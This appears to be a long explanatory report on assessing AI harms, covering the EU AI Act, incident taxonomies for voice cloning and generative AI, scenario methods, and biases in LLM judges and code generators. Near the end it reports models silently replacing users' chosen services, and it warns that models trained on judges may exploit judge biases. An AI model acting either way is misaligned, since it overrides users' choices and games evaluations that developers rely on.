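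The duty under Article 27 to assess one's own use of an AI system covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses screening software, although the software is high-risk and its provider therefore has duties under Article 9.

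Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 9 and 27.

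The amending regulation also makes it easier to test for bias. European law restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and the original Act's exception for bias detection covered only providers of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary. Legislators recognised that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system as well as from how it was developed.

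A law organised by use depends on someone classifying the use correctly, which can be difficult. Bogucka and colleagues rate the number-plate reader as "limited risk" because it processes personal data, but the Act does not use that criterion to decide which systems are high-risk. The imaginary hospital system is harder to classify because Annex III includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency, but does not mention allocating beds. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

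General chatbots are harder still to classify, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says it is for. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but the Dutch voters who asked chatbots which party to support were using products that companies sell for almost any purpose. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) note that legislators drafted the Act before generative AI became prominent, and doubt that detailed rules for particular technologies will last. They recommend laws that require general processes, such as assessing and reducing risk, with most of the technical detail in voluntary standards that are easier to update. Article 9 already describes a general process. A list of uses should also go out of date more slowly than a list of technologies, because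 uses such as hiring will presumably continue as technologies change, but it is a poor fit for a product without a particular use.

ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and how to document the results. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against it. A hospital could use it now to prepare for an assessment under Article 27, but following it would not prove that the hospital had met its legal duty.

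### From a category to an instruction

The railway company that sorts passenger complaints by emotion could draw on several of these documents to write one guideline. A general taxonomy includes quality-of-service harm, so the team would check whether the software works worse for some passengers. Mohammad's ethics sheet points the team to the labelling, where majority voting can discard the readings of people who share a passenger's dialect. A risk card would add the conditions for harm: the software rates an angry message as calm, staff answer the angriest messages first, and the passenger needs help the same day.

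With that information, the company can write an instruction for a named person: "Before launch, the head of customer service tests the ranking on 300 urgent complaints, half of them in regional dialects. If the ranking puts dialect complaints in the bottom half of the queue more often than the others, by over five percentage points, staff do not use it." The numbers are invented, and the company would have to choose its own based on how many delayed replies it can tolerate. Anyone can check afterwards whether the head of customer service ran the test and what the company did with the result.

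### Guidelines that a team can tick off

Guideline 8 in Constantinides and colleagues' list, on reporting results for different groups, covers the same problem in general terms. An engineer at the railway could compare accuracy for men and women and type "done, no difference by gender" into the tool, which would then move the card to the pile of guidelines the project already follows, even though nobody had examined dialects or the order in which staff answer messages. This is the main weakness of generic guidelines, and it is hard to avoid when they state what to do but not how. Constantinides and colleagues wrote them that way to help practitioners understand their goals more clearly, but it also lets a team pick the easiest test.

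The most direct remedy is to start with the use. If the engineer had begun by writing down that staff answer the angriest messages first, "no difference by gender" would look incomplete. Microsoft also requires teams to report to a central office any *sensitive uses*, such as those that could injure someone or affect their legal position. A reviewer there can reject a weak answer, but works for the same company and may feel the same pressure to release the product.

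Repeating the assessment helps when the use changes. Constantinides and colleagues recommend going through the guidelines again at each project milestone, and Allison-Hope and colleagues want risk assessment to be continuous. For example, if a hospital adopts a new surgery that lets patients leave sooner, predictions that were accurate last year may now keep beds reserved for people who have gone home.

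Allison-Hope and colleagues also argue that consulting stakeholders properly takes considerable investment and specialist skills. The imaginary team in Microsoft's guide talk among themselves to work out what patients could lose. A patient who once left hospital early to save money could have told them about the problem with the records at the first meeting.

No team has time to examine every harm in equal depth. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend ranking harms by three criteria from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights: how many people a harm affects, how serious it is, and whether anyone can put it right. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can pay later, though the patient may have gone into debt by then. A hospital cannot undo a patient's death after the loss of a bed too early, so the team should spend more time on that risk even if it affects fewer people.

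Staff also need to be able to answer honestly. Constantinides and colleagues warn that if an organisation's incentives are wrong, people may avoid the guidelines for fear of being held responsible. An engineer might, for example, write "done" instead of "not yet" to avoid blame.

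## How harms peculiar to an application are found

Someone has to think of the harms before a team can list them in an impact assessment. The imaginary hospital team in Microsoft's guide noticed the problem with low-income patients, but a real team might have missed it.

Researchers have tried to make these discoveries depend less on luck. Some collect incidents in which similar systems have hurt people, and work out who was harmed and how. Others describe an unreleased system and ask people to imagine what could go wrong.

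### Incidents involving synthetic voices

A speech generator turns text or recorded speech into new speech. Ordinary text-to-speech software uses a stock voice, while *voice cloning* software uses a sample of someone's voice to make any text sound as if that person had spoken it. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) classifies the harms these systems cause. The team, from Sony AI and the Technical University of Munich, searched three public databases of AI incidents and an internal one, and found 35 incidents between 2019 and 2023 in which it could trace the harm to generated speech. In one, a branch manager in Hong Kong paid fraudsters $35 million after hearing a fake version of the boss's voice. In another, a South Korean broadcaster had a dead singer's cloned voice perform new songs.

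The researchers first tried to label the incidents with existing categories from Shelby and colleagues, a 2023 revision of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, and the schemes that analysts use for two of the incident databases. They noted the harms and the people involved in each incident, but could not combine the existing categories into a scheme that captured what was distinctive about generated speech.

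One obstacle was that the revised taxonomy from Weidinger and colleagues treats impersonation as a kind of fraud. Twenty of the 35 incidents involved impersonation, but the team recorded fraud as the motive in only five of those. In other cases, trolls used voice actors' cloned voices to read out the actors' home addresses, and two days before an election, someone released a fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing how to rig it. The category of malicious use would cover both cases, but the team considered it too broad to help anyone decide what to do.

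A single label also could not show that an incident had harmed several people in different ways. When fraudsters clone a young man's voice and tell his grandparents that he has had a car accident, they harm him by misusing his voice and his grandparents by taking their money. The existing taxonomies also classified the damage without showing how it came about. To record the cause, Hutiri and colleagues borrowed the idea of a *pathway to harm* from environmental risk assessment, where it means the chain of events that must occur before damage is done. They then revised their scheme and relabelled the incidents several times until the scheme fitted the incidents.

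The finished scheme classifies each affected party by their *exposure* to the system.

| Exposure | Who this covers | Example from the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of | People whose voice the system copies, or whom it makes say things they never said | The grandson whose voice fraudsters cloned |
| Interacts with | People who hear the generated voice and are affected or deceived by it | The grandparents who answer the phone |
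| Suffers due to | People who bear the consequences, whether or not they heard the voice | The grandparents again, once they have lost money |
| Excluded from | People whom the system stereotypes, leaves out or treats as all alike | None |

The scheme also classifies those responsible. *Creators* train a system, while *deployers* use an existing one with little or no further training. Either may intend harm or cause it while pursuing something else. The motives of deployers who meant harm were fraud, lawlessness, trolling, swaying an election and polarising society. Where harm was a side effect, the motives included profit, entertainment and adding a feature to a product. The team found no incident of someone creating a speech generator to do harm.

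This extra detail is useful for cases that a general taxonomy would describe as economic loss. In 2005, the voice-over artist Greg Marston signed a contract that, without his realising it, allowed unlimited AI use of his voice. He later found a clone of it for sale on other companies' websites. The team calls this *identity hijack*, as distinct from identity theft. A thief needs to impersonate a particular person, such as a bank's customer, whereas the companies selling voices wanted a certain sound and did not care whose it was. Five incidents followed this pattern. A bank could respond to identity theft by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, but that would not help Marston, who needs a better contract or a share of the income.

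Some of the labels are less convincing. In two incidents, journalists cloned their own voices to show that they could get past the voice checks of banks and a government service. The team recorded fraud as the motive and financial loss as the harm, although it acknowledges that no harm occurred. Counting all 35 incidents as cases of harm would therefore include two that only demonstrated a hazard. It would also miss some harms, because one entry covers eight separate scams against older people in Newfoundland.

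### Following one swatting case through the scheme

*Swatting* means making a hoax emergency call so that armed police raid someone's home or close a school. One entry on the list concerns a wave of such calls across the United States, traceable to an account on the messaging app Telegram that sold swatting as a service and used synthetic voices to make the calls.

The entry lists nobody as the subject of the system, presumably because the caller needed a believable voice and not a particular person's. The police interacted with the voice and were deceived. The people they raided never heard it but may suffer injury, damage to their homes and psychological distress. Citizens in general may also suffer, because the calls take police away from real emergencies. The entry lists this as an abuse of public services, along with threats to national security and threats of terrorism. The person responsible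 is an anonymous deployer who intended harm and whose motive was lawlessness.

The hoax call deceives the police, but they also carry out the raid, so Hutiri and colleagues describe them as both affected and responsible. A label such as "misinformation" or "malicious use" would leave them out, even though they are probably best placed to stop a hoax after the call has come in.

Knowing who was exposed, and how, also helps in judging remedies. The team mentions AntiFake, a tool that slightly alters recordings before people publish them to make the voice harder to clone. It might protect a voice actor, but it wouldn't help against swatting, because the caller can use any voice. Tighter control over who may use a speech generator could help in both cases, at least until callers found a generator without such controls.

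The entry still omits details an investigator would want, such as what the voice said, why the officers believed it and whether anyone tried to check. The investigator would have to go back to the news report for those.

### Comparison with the general categories

Hutiri and colleagues compared their scheme with Shelby and colleagues' general list of harms and found that each lacked harms the other included. The general list omitted impersonation, identity hijack, copyright theft, coercion and the abuse of public services. Most of it concerns people who suffer because of a system, and much less of it concerns people whose voice or likeness the system uses. Hutiri and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Shelby and colleagues did not focus on AI that generates content.

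Many of the general harms never came up in the 35 incidents, including environmental damage, lost opportunities, alienation, extra work and the loss of a service or benefit. Their absence is weak evidence that speech generators do not cause them. A journalist would not report a data centre's electricity use as a speech-generator incident, because it is not a sudden event. Someone who has to type a name five ways before the software pronounces it properly has done extra work, but will probably not contact a newspaper.

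The "excluded from" category matters most for bias because it covers stereotyping and erasure. It would include a generator that produces convincing American accents but poor Nigerian ones. The reported incidents revealed harms that the general taxonomies lacked, but none fell into this category, so a scheme built only from incidents would have omitted it. The team kept the category because it expected such harms to occur in future and earlier taxonomies contained them. Its example is people with speech impediments, who could benefit greatly from generated speech but may find that nobody designed the systems for them.

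### 499 incidents involving generative AI

With 35 incidents, researchers can describe patterns but can say little about how common they are. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents in which systems that generate text, images, audio or video were at fault. The team selected these by hand from two public databases. Two researchers trained on a tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident, they recorded the kind of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every failure that had contributed.

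They began with published lists of harms and changed them to fit the incidents, ending with 41 harms in 12 categories. They call one new harm *overburdening ecosystems*. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors could not cope and closed their online submission pages. Existing taxonomies covered the slow decline of human creativity, but not editors being overwhelmed by machine-written submissions.

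The team also sorted the failures by when they arose. An incident could involve more than one.

| Stage | Occurrences | Most common failure at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not anticipated (6) |

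Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Hallucination was the failure that most often harmed users. It was a common failure in the 219 incidents involving text, while malicious use was the most common one for images, video and audio. Li and colleagues conclude that AI governance has to be specific to the application. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because the totals for text combine applications such as legal research tools and companion chatbots.

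In nearly all the incidents that combined hallucination with harm to civil rights, someone had presented invented material in court. A chatbot had produced a false citation and the person using it had failed to check it, so either a more accurate chatbot or a lawyer who looked up the cases would have prevented the harm. One Canadian lawyer who cited nonexistent cases in a divorce said she had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases.

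An earlier analysis of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the opposite pattern, in which most harm fell on the person using the system and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because a deepfake is usually a picture of someone else. But the two teams also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified them by hand. When an incident had more than two harms, Li and colleagues kept the two most severe, and judged severity partly by the scale of the party harmed. If a chatbot's false story embarrassed its user, defamed a stranger and misled the public, the user's embarrassment would be left out. This rule may have made harm to users look rarer than it was.

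The counts also include some harms that may never have occurred, because the researchers assumed the worst when a report was unclear about what happened. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. The researchers did not know whether this was the wrong decision for the dog, but they labelled the case as if it were.

Bias appears rarely in these results. Poor training data contributed to 25 incidents, about 5% of the total, and that category includes data with other faults as well as data that reflects society's prejudices. This doesn't mean that bias is a minor problem in generative AI, because biased decisions are less likely to be reported. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the American stock market, is obvious and newsworthy, while a job applicant rejected by a biased screener usually has nothing to report.

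### Working forward from imagined situations

In August 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had predicted their grades after the government cancelled school-leaving exams. About 40% received lower grades than expected, and poorer students were affected most. The government withdrew the grades, but universities had already begun to fill their places, and families and teachers were struggling with appeals. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to show how many people a developer would have had to think about in advance. Its method, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", is meant to make this easier.

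The user starts with a short description of the planned system, such as software that decides whether job applicants are qualified. A language model then suggests who could be affected. For hiring, the list included the applicant, other applicants, the hiring manager, the company, the developers and the applicant's family. The user also lists ways the system could misbehave. The affected parties become the rows and the misbehaviours the columns of an *ethical matrix*, a kind of table first used to discuss biotechnology in food production.

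For each cell, the software writes a *vignette*, a very short story without an ending. One vignette asks readers to imagine that they have applied for a job and that the system has wrongly judged them unqualified. They then complete the sentence "you may be harmed because". The team chose the second person after noticing in early trials that people seemed to engage more deeply when the story was about them.

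Small details of wording affected the answers. One scenario concerned software that detects toxic language in employees' emails. In a pilot, the vignettes did not mention what happened after the software detected such language, and people wrote about ways someone might misuse the software. Once the vignettes explained that the software would notify the employee's manager, people wrote about the consequences.

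Buçinca and colleagues tried the method on five systems: the hiring and email software, and software for assessing loan applications, moderating online posts and diagnosing disease. They varied the vignettes in four ways, with two options each, giving 16 columns. The system either detected something that wasn't there (a *false positive*) or missed something that was (a *false negative*). The error happened once or repeatedly, and was either egregious or of unstated severity. The vignette either named a type of harm, such as financial strain, or left it open.

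After removing careless respondents, the team had answers to the vignettes from 98 people recruited online and from GPT-3, an early large language model. Of the 4,113 answers, the team judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. The harms described in the rest varied sensibly with the system. Answers about hiring and loans mostly concerned lost opportunities and resources, while those about diagnosis mostly concerned poor service.

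The type of error also affected which harms people described. They more often described representational harm, such as a group having to read insults about itself, when moderation software missed a toxic post, and allocative harm when it wrongly flagged a harmless one. In the hiring scenario, one respondent described a harm that a developer could easily overlook, because it fell on an applicant the system had wrongly judged to be qualified rather than on the employer. The respondent imagined getting the job, losing it soon afterwards and then having trouble claiming unemployment benefits, and concluded that it might have been better never to have been hired.

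The team grouped the answers into kinds of harm, such as economic strain or damage to mental health, and counted how many kinds came up for each affected party.

| System | People only | GPT-3 only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emails | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Online posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

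People and GPT-3 produced about the same number of kinds of harm, and more when their answers were combined. The team presents this as a reason to use both. But each vignette got three answers from people and three from GPT-3, so the combined set had twice as many answers as either set alone. Six answers from people might also have produced more kinds than three. Better evidence for using both is that they emphasised different harms. Overall, people wrote more about representational and legal harms, and GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost resources and harm to well-being.

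Nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI then tried the results. Each first thought of harms a system might cause, then looked through the list for that system. All nine found sensible harms they believed they would have missed. One had not thought of content moderators, despite knowing how stressful their job is. Another was surprised to see mental health listed as a concern for people refused a loan.

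Participants disagreed about when to use the method. Some wanted it as a starting point for teams with no training. Others feared that such teams would copy the list into an impact assessment without thinking, and wanted them to try to identify harms on their own first, which Buçinca and colleagues also recommend. Several participants noted that someone still has to read hundreds of imagined harms and decide which ones deserve attention. One asked for severity scores, and another asked whose values those scores would reflect.

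### Connecting flaws in development to harms

A developer who learns that a diagnostic system could miss a disease still doesn't know which decision to change. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, adapted the ethical matrix to help with this. The columns of their matrix are five flaws that can enter a system while people collect its data, design it, test it or deploy it. They call these flaws "biases", although each is a possible cause of skew in the output, not the skew itself.

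The team applied the method to disease diagnosis and hiring. In each field it chose four affected parties: the patient or applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company. Combining these with five flaws gave 20 cases per field, or 40 in total. The team wrote the vignettes with help from ChatGPT. The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in technical subjects, who had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms per vignette from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. ChatGPT also answered the questions, as an additional respondent.

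Each cell in the matrix shows the harms that at least half the respondents chose, or the most often chosen ones if none reached half. This is the complete row for a patient.

| Flaw | What it means | Harms in the cell (share of respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The training data leave out part of the population | Worse health and well-being (60%); lost opportunity (53%) |
| Measurement | Developers use a poor stand-in for what they want to measure | Worse health and well-being (63%) |
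| Algorithmic | A design choice causes more errors for some groups | Worse health and well-being (80%) |
| Evaluation | Developers test the system on people or conditions unlike those it will meet | Worse health and well-being (56%); lost opportunity (56%); loss of a service or benefit (50%) |
| Deployment | People use the system for something its developers did not intend | Worse health and well-being (47%); alienation (42%) |

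Each flaw had its own story. For the algorithmic flaw, a hospital assesses pregnancies with a formula that relies too heavily on age, so it rates a young woman with raised blood pressure as low-risk. For the evaluation flaw, developers test a tooth decay detector only in city clinics with modern X-ray machines, and it misses cavities at community health centres with older machines. For the deployment flaw, clinics let a chatbot decide who gets therapy, although its developers built it to assist therapists. Many respondents chose alienation for the deployment story, and the team suggests they imagined being shut out when a machine replaced a person.

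The same flaws led to different answers in hiring. Lost opportunity was the most common harm for applicants under four of the five flaws, while loss of a service or benefit was slightly more common under the algorithmic flaw. A developer could use the two matrices to argue for spending money early. Someone who might regard test data drawn only from city clinics as a technical detail will probably take more interest on learning that patients could go without treatment as a result.

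However, the vignettes already contain much of the answer. The one about unrepresentative hiring data says that the system often rejects women and people from small towns "even if they have the right skills". Respondents then choose from a list that includes missing out on a job because the AI misjudged their qualifications. The fact that 58% chose it is evidence that they read the story, but not that unrepresentative data would lead to unfair rejections at a real company. The percentages are also easy to misread, because 80% in the patient's row is the share of respondents who chose a harm, not the probability that a patient will suffer it.

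Tantalaki and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed between flaws by more than chance would explain. The evidence was strong only for marginalised groups of patients (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large difference about once in a thousand studies). For individual patients, p was 0.072, which meets only the looser-than-usual threshold the team chose for exploratory work. If respondents had chosen a harm unusually often for one flaw, the team then added it to the matrix. Each vignette had only about 16 answers, so a few could be enough to add a harm. Three of 19 respondents added "increased labour" to the patient's row under deployment. In the hiring matrix, a single answer out of 18 linked the misuse of screening software to "technology-facilitated violence" against applicants.

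The team acknowledges that some respondents selected violence when the story contained none. It says the matrices record perceptions and do not establish causes, and it suggests asking experts and people who hold the roles. A student may well have been a patient or a job applicant, but has probably never run a hospital.

### What incidents and scenarios miss

Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. Harm that builds up gradually, such as people losing the ability to think critically because they rely on chatbots, rarely fits that definition. Other harms fit it but go unreported. For example, students and employees who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it. Hutiri and colleagues add that even a complete record would contain only past harms, so it could not help the first people to suffer a new one.

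Scenarios avoid these limits in principle, because anyone can write a vignette about an error that goes on for ten years. But the vignette has to make the repetition clear to respondents. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the harms people described for single errors and for repeated ones. The wording had changed only from "a post" to "posts", so respondents may not have noticed.

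Incidents also help to fill a gap in the scenarios. In both studies, every vignette begins with a system that makes errors or that people have built, tested or used badly, but the speech generator in the swatting case worked perfectly. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that harm can also come from malicious use, or from a system doing what its owners intended. Malicious use was the most common failure in the incidents Li and colleagues studied, so a company planning a speech generator could complete all 16 columns and still miss the most frequently reported danger. Users of the method choose their own columns, so the company could add one for a caller who uses the voice to deceive someone.

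Neither scenario study checked its predictions against what happened after a real system's release. Until someone does, a harm from a vignette is a suggestion about where to look. Suppose a company makes synthetic voices for people who have lost the ability to speak. From reported incidents, it would learn to protect its customers' old recordings from fraudsters, but not how the voice works for a customer who speaks Welsh at home and English at work, since nobody has reported such a case. If the company asks that customer to imagine using the voice for a week, she might worry that it will mispronounce her children's names. The company can then have the voice read out 200 Welsh names and 200 English ones, and ask Welsh speakers to count the mistakes.

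## Describing a bias that belongs to one application

If the Welsh speakers count far more mistakes in the Welsh names than in the English ones, the company can report the finding under a standard heading, quality-of-service harm, because the voice works worse for people who speak one language. Other biases are harder to classify because they don't disadvantage any social group. For example, a model that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first.

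### Three ways a bias can belong to an application

Some biases can be defined only within a particular task. For example, when a programmer asks a model to fix some code, the model may replace the speech recognition service the programmer chose with another company's. A translation app can't show this bias, because its user hasn't chosen a service for the app to replace.

Some familiar biases appear only under conditions specific to a task. A model that sorts emergency calls may give a stabbing the same priority whatever the attacker's religion, but change the priority of a call about an abandoned bag if the caller says the owner looked Muslim.

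Other familiar biases have a consequence specific to the task. Emphasizing how well a woman copes would probably help her in a job reference, but in the notes that care managers use to decide how much help she needs at home, it could lead them to deny her that help.

This division was made for the examples that follow and does not come from a published taxonomy. A bias can fall under more than one heading.

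### A procedure for describing such a bias

The steps below combine practices from several studies. They are a synthesis, not a published standard, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. State what the system should do. Otherwise a tester cannot tell a bias from a tilt that the task justifies.
2. Name the feature that should not matter, and write *counterfactual pairs*, which are inputs that differ only in that feature.
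3. Find the conditions under which the feature changes the output.
4. Work out who loses what, including people who never use the system.
5. Have two people look for the bias independently in two general taxonomies. Each person records whether a category covers it, covers it too broadly to suggest a test, or whether the bias is split between categories or absent.
6. Try the same contrast in another task. If the bias turns up there as well, it does not belong to the first task alone.

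The fifth step resembles Hutiri and colleagues' comparison of harms from generated speech with a general list of harms. Checking a second taxonomy helps avoid mistaking a gap in one list for a gap in all of them. The last step is easy to skip because it requires another experiment, but that experiment can show that the description from the earlier steps is wrong.

### Models that grade other models' answers

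Developers comparing a new model with an old one may have thousands of pairs of answers to assess. They often give the job to another language model, called a *judge*, which reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Its choice shouldn't depend on the answers' order, their length or which model wrote them. If it does, the developers may release the worse model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of giving better answers, which would harm its users too.

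In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges for position bias by swapping the order of the answers in 439 pairs and counting how often the verdict changed. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when a judge saw an identical pair again, since those changes may happen without a swap. Swapping accounted for 37 and 21 changed verdicts per 100 in two judges from 2024, but for at most 6 per 100 in each of five judges from 2026.

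The team also tested eight *typed decision models*, which are much cheaper to run and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias, which changed up to 24 verdicts per 100. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that hardly reacts to order when it writes out its verdicts. The team could not tell from the experiment whether the extra training or the different way of answering brought the bias back. Either way, a description of position bias in grading has to include what kind of judge gave the verdict.

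Length bias has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favored padded answers, and the 2026 language models are biased against them. In the benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues started from, only the worse answer had padding, so a judge with this newer bias would have looked accurate. When they padded the better answer instead, all five 2026 models showed a bias against it. Whether this is a fault depends on the first step of the procedure. The judges' instructions were to ignore length, but a user in a hurry could reasonably prefer the answer without padding.

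Adding an invented citation to the better answer reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. This result raises a similar doubt, because some of the citations were implausible and distrusting them may have been sound judgement. The team says only a test with real citations could settle the matter.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over other models'. It is difficult to test because a strong model may have written the better answer. Often choosing its own answers therefore doesn't prove that a judge is biased, just as often recommending two Dutch parties doesn't prove that a chatbot is. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites researchers who use tasks with verifiable answers to separate harmful self-preference from deserved wins.

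Researchers had already listed these biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to find new ones automatically in *BIASSCOPE*. Their program starts with seven known biases. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of them, for example by making the answer longer, while trying to keep its final result the same. A smaller model then judges the pairs and explains its verdicts. The teacher reads the explanations for the wrong verdicts and names any bias it detects. To check a new bias, the teacher rewrites answers in a separate test set to exploit it. If the judge then makes more errors, the program keeps the bias and uses it in the next round.

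The program found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. They included "novelty bias", which means overrating unusual answers, and "exact match bias", a preference for answers that repeat the wording of a source. The totals are too high to take literally, because the program counts any rise in errors as a bias. In one judge, it counted "moral licensing" because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts in a test set of 620 pairs. "Numerical bias" means getting sums wrong, which doesn't necessarily involve favoring one kind of answer. The same judge also had an "educational value bias", an "educational bias", an "explanation bias" and an "elaboration bias", which all seem to describe a preference for detail.

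Length probably explains part of the effect too. In a check on two judges, the rewritten answers raised the error rate by about 21 percentage points on average. Cutting those answers back to roughly their original length reduced the rise to 2.2 points, although the cuts may also have removed wording that swayed the judge. The program is good at finding suspected biases, but someone still has to merge the duplicates and test each one properly.

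Researchers have made the same comparison in hiring and found self-preference there as well as in grading. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found it in models that screen résumés. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven models write a cover letter for each of 500 candidates, then had nine of the models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the scorers saw both the CV and the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically none.

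All nine scorers tended to rank letters lower when they were written by two small models that applicants can run for free on their own laptops. In the worst combination, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the models that wrote the letters. Pagan and colleagues trace most of this to style, such as how readable a letter is and how closely it matches the advertisement.

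Self-preference can therefore occur wherever a model evaluates text that a model may have written. Who it harms depends on the task, and may be a developer or an applicant without a subscription. Position bias isn't confined to grading either, since résumés also come in an order. *Fallacy oversight* is arguably more specific to grading. A judge with this bias accepts an answer because the result is right and overlooks the broken reasoning that led to it, whereas a cover letter has no worked solution to check.

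### Code generators that favour certain companies

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Invisible Hand* how one of them asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed the bug when given the same request.

The team calls a model's preference for certain companies' services *provider bias*. To measure it, they generated 17,014 requests covering 30 purposes, such as sending email or recognising speech, and gave them to seven models. Some requests were for new code, and others included code for the model to debug, translate or extend.

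For new code, they measured how unevenly the models used different companies' services with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\text{sum of } |x_i - x_j| \text{ over every pair of companies}}{n \times \text{total number of uses}}$$

Here *n* is the number of companies whose services appeared, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are how often the models used the two companies in a pair. The index is 0 if every company appears equally often. Suppose ten companies appear in 100 programs, one of them 91 times and the others once each. The counts differ by 90 in nine pairs and are equal in the rest, so the index is 810 divided by 1,000, or 0.81. The median in the study was 0.80. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google.

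An uneven distribution is not necessarily a bias. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with market shares in cloud hosting, where Amazon had 32% and Microsoft 23%. Amazon's services appeared in over 30% of the programs and Microsoft's in 2%. However, a programmer wants the service that suits the project, which may not be the most popular one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, found that the quality of models' code differed by up to 84% between libraries that do similar things. A model that chooses the library it writes the best code with may help the programmer, even if a smaller company loses business.

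The correct behaviour is clearer when users supply their own code, because the model should keep their service unless they ask for a change. Models replaced it in 11,582 of about 571,000 responses, or 2%. The rate was lowest, at 0.3%, for adding tests or new functions, and highest for translating or debugging the code. The models replaced Microsoft's services most often. In a study, 87% of participants did not notice the replacement. Users who miss it could end up paying for a service they did not want or breaking their employer's rules.

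These results don't show whether models favour the companies that made them. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested ten models linked to companies that sell such services, and three control models with no such link. For each linked model, they calculated how much more often it chose its company's services than the control models did. This removes preferences that any model might have, such as for well-documented services. Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own company when they wrote code directly. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

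The same model's gap grew to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent writing ten-file programs. When it used a Google service in the first file, Google also accounted for about 90% of the services in later, unrelated files. Some of this persistence may be the model's usual preference, since it chose Google for the first file in 76% of runs. Catal and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence of intent.

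A preference for certain companies could also appear in other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues cite signs of it in recommendations about finance and health. But a model can silently replace a service only if the user has already chosen one and handed over the work that contains it. This makes silent replacement a more distinctive bias than the uneven choices in new code, though a much rarer one.

### Whether categories for social groups have a place for these biases

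Most taxonomies put bias under discrimination. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reproduces definitions from Slattery and colleagues, in which unfair discrimination is unequal treatment of individuals or groups, "often based on race, gender, or other sensitive characteristics". Because of the word "often", an assessor could stretch this definition to cover provider bias by treating Microsoft as a group. The definition still would not cover bias based on the order of answers, because coming second does not make an answer part of a group.

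The table shows how one person might code four of these biases. It is only an illustration, and the procedure requires a second person.

| Bias | MIT repository | Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge favours an answer for its position | Too broad: lack of robustness | Absent |
| Judge favours its own answers | Absent | Absent |
| Code generator favours certain companies in new code | Too broad: power centralisation | Too broad: economic loss |
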